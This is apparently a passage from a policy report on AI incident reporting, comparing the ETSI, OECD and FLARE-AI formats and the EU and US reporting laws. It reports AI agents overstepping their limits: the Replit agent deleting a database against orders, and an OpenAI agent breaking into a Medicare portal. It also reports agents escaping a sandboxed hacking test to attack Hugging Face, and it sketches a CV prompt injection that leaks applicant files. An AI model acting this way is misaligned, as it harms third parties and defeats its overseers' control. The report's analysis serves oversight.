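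A programmer could correct the punctuation in an hour, but the places where the schema contradicts the text are harder to fix. The text lets a reporter choose several values from most lists or write a new one, while the schema allows exactly one listed value and no free text. The submitter field is supposed to contain a name, an address, an email and a stakeholder group according to the text, but the schema accepts only a phrase such as "AI system user", so there is nowhere to put the email address.

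Both the text and the schema are binding parts of the specification, so neither clearly overrides the other. Two companies could reasonably repair the schema in different ways, and one company's software would then reject the other's records, which an exchange format is meant to prevent.

The free-text option causes a milder version of the same problem, even if everyone follows ETSI's text. One reporter might describe EchoLeak's harm as "loss of confidentiality" and another as "data breach", and a program that tallies harms would count them separately. Without free text, both would have to choose a poor match from the list. The usual compromise is to allow free text, review it regularly and add common answers to the list. ETSI doesn't describe a process for this.

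### How FLARE-AI works

FLARE-AI, the reporting system Longpre and colleagues built after their survey, is designed around the reporter's needs. It builds on an earlier form for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI, described in Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025). That paper recommends that reports of bad outputs include how often those outputs appear for relevant prompts. FLARE-AI has an optional field for this frequency. ETSI reprints the earlier form in its annex, but its own container has no such field.

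A report begins with three yes-or-no questions. One is whether the problem involves child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic. Possessing or sending such material can be illegal even as evidence, so answering "yes" ends the report and sends the person to the proper authorities. Of the 12 systems in the survey, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on this.

The other two questions sort the report into one of four types.

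| | Could not be used with bad intent | Could be used with bad intent |
|---|---|---|
| No harm yet | Hazard | Vulnerability |
| Harm has occurred | Real-world incident | Security incident |

The reporter then sees only the questions that apply to that type. Six fields are required: a reporter identifier, the AI system, the classification, a description, the kind of impact and the time. Contact details are optional. The full form has between 17 and 30 fields, depending on the earlier answers.

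EchoLeak would go under vulnerabilities, which leads to questions about the attacker. The Replit deletion is harder to place because the question is whether someone *could* use the flaw with bad intent. Nobody attacked the agent, which suggests a real-world incident, but a saboteur could presumably exploit an agent that deletes databases against orders. A careful reporter might therefore answer "yes" and file a security incident that had no attacker. Asking separately whether anyone did misuse the system would avoid this.

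This kind of branching still handles the split between safety and security better than ETSI's separate containers do. The reporter doesn't have to know which community should deal with the problem, and a parent reporting a chatbot's bad advice never sees a question about attack methods.

The finished report is a JSON or JSON-LD file. JSON-LD is JSON in which fields can link to shared definitions and other data. For example, the AI system field can link to the developer's page about that model, so software can recognise that two reports concern the same model even if they spell its name differently.

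Longpre and colleagues give a sample record about a researcher who used ordinary queries to extract part of the internal weights of OpenAI's models. Like ETSI's container, the record has a field for severity. It also has separate fields for how common the flaw is, what access an attacker needs and when the reporter plans to publish, so a security team could sort reports by these too.

The sample also shows how easily people can fill in structured fields incorrectly. The description names two models, ada and babbage, but the system field lists GPT-3.5-Turbo. The record also classifies the case as having caused real-world harm, although it describes only the researcher's own test, which Kumar and colleagues would count as a research demonstration. Since even the designers' own example is debatable, we should expect ordinary reporters to disagree often about how to fill in these fields.

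FLARE-AI has no dedicated fields for an agent's tool calls or memory either, but it has an optional field for a session identifier, which the developer can use to find the matching log. This suits agents fairly well, because the operator usually has the full evidence and the reporter doesn't. If Lemkin had given Replit a session identifier, its engineers could have gone straight to the right conversation, though outsiders would have learned nothing from the identifier.

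### One report, several recipients

In the last step, the reporter downloads the file and chooses who should receive it. FLARE-AI suggests developers, security agencies and databases based on the reporter's answers. The researcher with the prompt injection could fill in one form instead of six, and FLARE-AI would convert the report to suit each recipient. Conversion works partly because the form collects flaws, harms, tactics and impacts separately, which leaves less to guess.

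Some fields still depend on knowledge that reporters don't have. Academic researchers who tried early versions pointed out that an outsider often can't tell whether training data or a system prompt caused a problem. They suggested making such fields optional and noting that the answer is only the reporter's best assessment. A recipient who converts that answer to a CWE class should keep the note so that readers don't mistake a guess for a confirmed cause.

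Sending one report to many organisations also increases the risk that details of an unfixed attack will leak. Longpre and colleagues' design would reduce this risk by giving developers the full technical details and incident databases only the public information. But a flaw that affects ten companies still has to be reported to all ten, and everyone should keep quiet until the slowest has fixed it. Somebody has to coordinate that timing, in addition to providing a common form.

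CERT/CC may fill that role. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, which CERT/CC already uses to coordinate the disclosure of software vulnerabilities. CERT/CC staff would review a report, contact the affected companies where warranted, and issue CVE identifiers. This connection is probably the most valuable part of the project, because it links a new reporting form to people with decades of experience handling vulnerability reports. It helps less with flaws that don't qualify for a CVE identifier, such as most jailbreaks.

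### A small core without a name

CVE spread because customers wanted it and because competing companies could add its small core to their own databases. The three AI formats also have small cores, with six to eight required fields each. But none of them gives an incident a shared name, which was the most important part of CVE's core.

If Lemkin, Replit and a journalist each reported the database deletion, the OECD's framework would produce three reports with three titles. In FLARE-AI, the reports would have three identifiers, because the identifier in its sample record belongs to the report rather than the incident. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default, which protects reporters but prevents it from comparing new reports with old ones. Security researchers warned its designers that near-identical reports could flood the system and suggested software that detects similar meanings, which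 the recipients of the reports would have to run.

Each format should have a field for an AI Incident Database number or a CVE identifier. Reporters should be able to leave it empty for the recipient to fill in later, since they rarely know whether someone else has reported the same event. Adding the field would take very little work, and it would let people combine records without agreeing on any of the other fields.

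All three formats have reasonably neutral owners. The OECD is an intergovernmental body, ETSI is a standards organisation, and Longpre and colleagues publish FLARE-AI as open-source code. Someone still has to maintain FLARE-AI's connections to dozens of recipients, which break whenever a recipient changes its form. FLARE-AI also lets organisations replace its categories with their own. This makes it easier to adopt, but if many organisations do this, their reports will again have categories that don't match.

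The main thing all three formats lack is a recipient that requires them. The OECD's policy database entry, *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents*, lists the framework as non-binding. ETSI wrote its specification with the reporting duties in the EU's AI Act in mind, so European regulators are the obvious candidates to require it, but they would first need a schema that works.

### Who uses them so far

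The OECD framework has the clearest influence. ETSI copied its fields, and Longpre and colleagues report that some countries, including the Netherlands, use it to share information internally. The OECD planned to let the public submit reports to its incident monitor in the same format. This would test the framework on a large scale, but there was still no public form at the time of the FLARE-AI survey.

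There is less evidence that anyone uses ETSI's format. Its sample directory has three entries, all for ETSI's own resources, and one has a placeholder in its address. ETSI did tell other standards bodies about the work early. The International Telecommunication Union's *LS/i on new work item in ETSI TC SAI* (2025) is ETSI's notice to that United Nations agency, sent seven months before publication.

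FLARE-AI launched on 1 July 2026 as a working demo. Its developers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and MITRE. Longpre and colleagues write that several organisations have committed to integrate with it. But according to Zhu and colleagues, the demo delivers reports to only a few organisations that have agreed to receive them. For the rest, it produces a file and a list of suggested recipients, and the reporter must send the file.

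An organisation that advised on the FLARE-AI form hasn't necessarily agreed to act on the reports. Security researchers also tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had found, which helped remove confusing terms and add "unknown" options. Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports or gets flaws fixed sooner, which Longpre and colleagues leave to future work.

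The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) could matter more than any of these, because companies around the world already follow its standards. *When it comes to AI incidents* said that ETSI and ISO were both considering whether to build on the OECD framework, and Longpre and colleagues name ISO among the bodies developing standards for reporting AI flaws. If ISO starts from the OECD's fields, as ETSI did, records should be fairly easy to convert between the two formats. If it starts from security standards, there could be two international formats that divide the field as the forms do now.

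On 4 August 2026, the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) asked for comments on the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), through which organisations would confidentially share information about AI security incidents. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the alliance of companies behind it has more than 100 members. SAFE would pass the information to affected organisations, look for patterns and publish recommendations. Members would have to share information by set deadlines, such as notifying customers within 72 hours.

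SAFE's members would both write and read the reports, so they would have a direct reason to agree on one format. The OECD and ETSI can't create that kind of demand by publishing a specification. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, said in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) that there had been "very little pushback" against the idea. But a company risks much more by telling 100 others about its own incidents than by supporting a proposal to share them.

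## Reporting to regulators: triggers, deadlines and protection for reporters

SAFE's members would share incidents with each other by agreement, but a regulator can require a report from an unwilling company. In July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027.

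The table compares the main European and American duties as of December 2026. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most software products sold in the EU, including many agents, though it isn't specifically about AI.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | Makers of high-risk systems, to a national authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or an infringement across several countries |
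| AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | Makers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure |
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Developers of very large models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
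| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California | The same kind of developer, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Cyber Resilience Act | A vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or a severe security incident | Makers of software and devices, to a national response team and ENISA | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for details, and a final report later |

These deadlines generally run from when the company learns of the problem, not from when it happens.

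### Start dates and forms

Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it binds almost no one yet. It covers only "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and the rules that define this category have been postponed. The Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 regulation that delayed parts of the AI Act, postponed those rules without changing Article 73's own date. Under the text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the rules apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products, such as toys and lifts, from 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the official reason in its recitals, which is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

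A system already on the market by the relevant date stays outside the rules unless its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that sells a hiring tool in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design may therefore never have to file an Article 73 report on it. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. The European Commission published the reporting template with *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), more than two years before anyone will need it.

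Since August 2025, Article 55 has required makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents. They must do so "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*), but the article sets no number of days. The deadlines in the table come from the code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply. The code also calls for updates every four weeks until the company has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

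The two American laws have a much higher threshold. "Catastrophic" means, roughly, more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists what a New York report must contain:

- the date
- the reasons the incident qualifies
- a short, plain description
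- whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model

California requires the same four items, so one form could serve both states. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) identifies the deadline as the main difference. New York's office may accept a federal standard in place of its own, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. The four items are enough to alert an official, but not enough to investigate an agent, because none of them requires the model's version or any record of the agent's actions.

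The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty started on 11 September 2026 and also covers products that were on sale before then. For an exploited vulnerability, the final report is due 14 days after a fix is available. The manufacturer files through a single platform that ENISA runs, so the national team and ENISA receive the same report.

### Harm and vulnerability

Article 73 applies only when there is harm. EchoLeak had no documented harm, so it would fall outside Article 73 however many companies used Copilot. The Replit deletion falls outside CVE because CVE requires a vulnerability.

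The Replit deletion would probably fall outside Article 73 too. A coding agent isn't normally a high-risk system, and 100 hours of lost work on a demo app is unlikely to count as "serious harm to property". The Cyber Resilience Act wouldn't have covered EchoLeak either, because the Act requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the vulnerability. So the two best-known agent failures of 2025 probably wouldn't have triggered a mandatory report under any of these laws, even if all of them had been in force.

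Most of the duties apply only once something has gone wrong. The exception is the American rule on deception, which requires developers to report a hazard. They must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

It seems better to send unexploited vulnerabilities to the organisations that already coordinate fixes, and to send regulators only reports of harm, exploitation and agents that escape control. Extending the other laws to hazards in the same way could bring regulators a report of every prompt injection, and they would soon have a backlog like the NVD's. Regulators would still need a link to the vulnerability record, because the next incident may have the same cause.

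### One failure, three reports

Suppose that in January 2028 a Dublin company releases an agent that screens job applications, and also uses it for its own hiring. Customers install the agent as software, and it runs on another company's model. An applicant hides instructions in a CV, and the agent emails that applicant the files of 3,000 others.

| Report | Recipient | Deadline | What this recipient particularly needs |
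|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incident (AI Act) | Irish market surveillance authority | 15 days | How the agent's behaviour led to the harm |
| Exploited vulnerability (Cyber Resilience Act) | National response team and ENISA | 24 hours, 72 hours, and 14 days after a fix | How the attack works, and where the product is on sale |
| Personal data breach (GDPR, the EU's privacy law) | Data protection authority | 72 hours | How many people and records, and the likely consequences for them |

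The company must file three reports, or five if we count each stage of the second separately. We include the first because the leak probably counts as a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, though this is not certain. The company may also have to tell the 3,000 applicants. The maker of the underlying model might have to report to the AI Office. If the Dublin company had also made the model, it would send its serious incident report to the AI Office, which would pass the information to the Irish authority.

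All three reports cover who the company is, which product and version failed, when the failure began and when the company noticed, what happened, and what the company has done about it. The company could enter these facts once, then add the fields specific to each recipient. The reports would also need a common reference number, or three Irish offices might not realise they were investigating the same email.

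Small changes to the story would change what the company must report. If nobody had hidden anything and the agent had sent the files by mistake, there would be no exploited vulnerability to report, though the company might still have to report a severe security incident. If a researcher had found the trick and told the company before anyone used it, the company would not have to file any of the three reports.

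### The Medicare breach

None of these laws would have helped the Australian government much in the summer of 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found the breach in a later review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and had documented it by 12 August. It told Services Australia, which runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach.

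OpenAI sent its notice at 2.42am, Australian time, to an inbox for security tips from the public. Services Australia had a round-the-clock security centre, but staff checked that inbox only once a day and found the email about 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

The email described a "security vulnerability", explained how the model had made the server carry out instructions, and offered a briefing. OpenAI's own agent had already used the vulnerability, so this was an incident, but Services Australia at first handled the email as a tip. The same email would have been a good report from an outside researcher who had only found the weakness. Reporting the incident as a vulnerability caused a delay of a day and a half, or more counting the weekend that followed.

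Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may have been compromised.

If OpenAI learned of the breach on 12 August, a 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 15 August and a 15-day deadline by 27 August. Neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days before 12 August, because a company can't report a breach it hasn't noticed. The four AI-specific duties in the table also require reports to go to the developer's regulators, so an office in New York could have received a report on time without anyone in Canberra being told. When an agent breaks into a stranger's computer, the victim is neither a customer nor a user of the product, and reporting laws should require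 the company to tell that victim directly.

### What OpenAI chose to publish

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune. The best known became public on 16 July, when Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous agent had attacked it. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its agents were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, and had escaped from an internal test of their hacking skills.

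OpenAI also told the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act made this incident reportable, but that similar ones in future may not be. The weak point is unreleased models, because Article 55 applies once a model is on the market. OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible had never been released, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Act also exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions, and it is open to argument which of these describes an agent that was supposed to stay in a sandbox.

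California's law has the opposite gap. It covers models that a developer uses only internally, but a break-in that injures nobody and causes no catastrophe doesn't have to be reported unless the deception rule applies. Neither law may therefore require a report when an unreleased model hacks another company.

Two other cases show that the European reporting threshold is unclear. OpenAI filed an incident report about agents that had taken over a German wiki, although nothing was stolen and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. It filed no formal report about an incident involving RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language. A Commission spokesperson confirmed the absence of a formal RubyGems report in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026), which adds that the law doesn't make entirely clear how serious an incident has to be to require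 a report.

These disclosures are valuable. Services Australia apparently hadn't noticed the break-in, so the public might never have heard of it without OpenAI's review. But *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that companies decide how, when and what to report. Outsiders can't tell how thorough OpenAI's search was or which cases it left out, so the 19 cases don't show how often its agents misbehave, or whether they are worse than those of a company that searched less thoroughly or published less.

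The AI Office also judged that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient, and it sent both companies formal questions, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of reporting by Euronews. Anthropic's case concerned a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month.

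### Mandatory, voluntary and public reports

Well before these incidents, CSET, the Georgetown research group, proposed combining three kinds of reporting in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024). Companies would have to report certain incidents, organisations and individuals could report others to an official body, and the public, including journalists, could report whatever they see. An independent agency would investigate the most significant cases.

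The argument rests on experience in other sectors. In American healthcare, voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. Transport has investigative boards that look for root causes. In cybersecurity, the US government has moved from voluntary standards towards mandates.

The three agent cases support the proposal quite well, because each became known in a different way and no single channel would have covered all three. Lemkin, a customer, made the Replit deletion public. Researchers voluntarily reported EchoLeak to Microsoft. Only OpenAI had the logs that connected its agent to the Medicare portal, and a duty to report matters most in cases like this, where only the company knows what happened.

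CSET later listed what a mandatory report should contain, including the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, who was affected and the circumstances. It suggests using the same list as a template for voluntary and public reports. This would make reports easier to compare, but members of the public can rarely supply technical data, so those fields have to be optional for them.

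Some companies will also search less for incidents if the law punishes them for what they find, a drawback of mandates that the hybrid scheme doesn't remove. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its old logs, and a diplomatic row followed. The law could require companies to search as well as report, or it could be more lenient with those that come forward, as American aviation is with pilots.

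### Could aviation's system work for AI?

American aviation combines mandatory and voluntary reporting. Airlines must immediately report accidents to a federal investigation board. People can report near misses and honest mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976.

A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace can send NASA a report within ten days. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, send the pilot a receipt, and add the anonymous report to a public database. If the aviation regulator, the FAA, discovers the violation by other means, it can still put the violation on record, but it normally waives the penalty if the pilot has the receipt. The waiver doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, or pilots who committed another violation in the previous five years. The FAA first tried to run the system itself, but pilots were reluctant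 to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA runs it instead.

AI companies have similar reasons to be cautious. The Fable 5 export controls showed that a government may act on a reported jailbreak before anyone has compared it with what other models can do. The Commission's assurance that reporting isn't an admission of wrongdoing helps a little, but the AI Office would still both receive the report and have the power to impose fines.

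Removing names from reports protects AI developers much less than it protects pilots. Thousands of crews fly the same type of aircraft, so an anonymous account of a confusing cockpit display could come from any of them. Only a handful of companies could have an unreleased model that breaks out of a hacking test, so competitors would probably guess which one it was. They would learn little from an account vague enough to prevent this.

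Aviation and AI also differ in their incentives to report. Pilots are on board when something goes wrong, and airlines that fly the same aircraft all benefit from learning about its faults. AI companies build rival systems in secret, and one company's embarrassing incident may bring another company customers. Aviation also protects individuals who make honest mistakes. Extending that protection to a whole company could excuse months of poor monitoring, and it would be hard to justify to a victim like Services Australia, which needs to know whose agent broke in.

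Anonymous reporting may work better for engineers at ordinary companies. Many thousands of them now run agents, often on the same few AI models. If one of them gives an agent too much access and catches it just before it deletes a database, an anonymous report would reveal little about the employer and could warn everyone else who uses the same tool. Engineers at AI developers could report the same way, but they would be less likely to stay anonymous. A neutral body like NASA would have to run the channel, and harm to outsiders would still require a named report.

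### Protection for people who find flaws

Employees have the best legal protection. California protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. The EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and they also protect contractors and others who learn of a breach through work. New York's final law has no whistleblower protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

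Outside researchers have less protection. Both states let members of the public report critical safety incidents, but this doesn't protect them from the consequences of how they got the evidence. Testing a model for flaws often breaks the company's terms of use, and the company can close the researcher's account or sue.

Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has told its prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. The policy doesn't bind companies. It covers security flaws, so it isn't clear that it applies to someone testing whether a hiring agent discriminates against older applicants. In 2024 researchers asked for an exemption from a copyright law that bans bypassing technical protections, so that they could test AI for bias and other harms. The US Copyright Office recommended against the exemption, largely because the obstacles the researchers described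 came from companies' control of their own platforms, not from that law.

A safe harbour, in which the company promises not to sue or ban people who follow certain rules, would deal with those obstacles directly. It should cover safety flaws as well as security flaws. The rules need limits so that thieves can't gain protection by claiming to be researchers. Reasonable rules would require people to test only systems that the company has opened to testing, stop if they reach other people's data, and report promptly. OpenAI's agent would have broken the first rule, even though OpenAI reported the breach through a channel meant for researchers.

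### An information-sharing centre

Banks, hospitals and power companies already have information sharing and analysis centres, where members warn each other about attacks. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for a similar centre for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security. SAFE is a private plan with a similar purpose. Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

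The Hugging Face breach shows what a centre could do. Hugging Face had evidence of an attack by an unknown agent, and OpenAI had the logs of the agent that carried it out. A centre that received both could have matched them by time and internet address, without either company publishing anything. Arnold and Llerena go further and conclude from the case that the US needs better requirements to share such information.

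A voluntary centre probably isn't enough. Members gain most from warnings about attacks on themselves and least from admitting that their own agent attacked someone else, so they are most likely to delay those admissions. Companies may also hold back if they expect the centre to pass everything to a regulator. The centre could promise confidentiality for near misses and technical details without changing the legal duty to report harm, much as pilots can report to NASA in confidence but airlines must still report a crash.

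Limiting a centre to members is a further problem, because an agent could break into the computers of any organisation on the internet. Services Australia, for example, had no reason to join a group of AI companies before June 2026. A members-only centre would need a public list of emergency contacts for non-members, and a rule that the company whose agent broke in calls the victim first.
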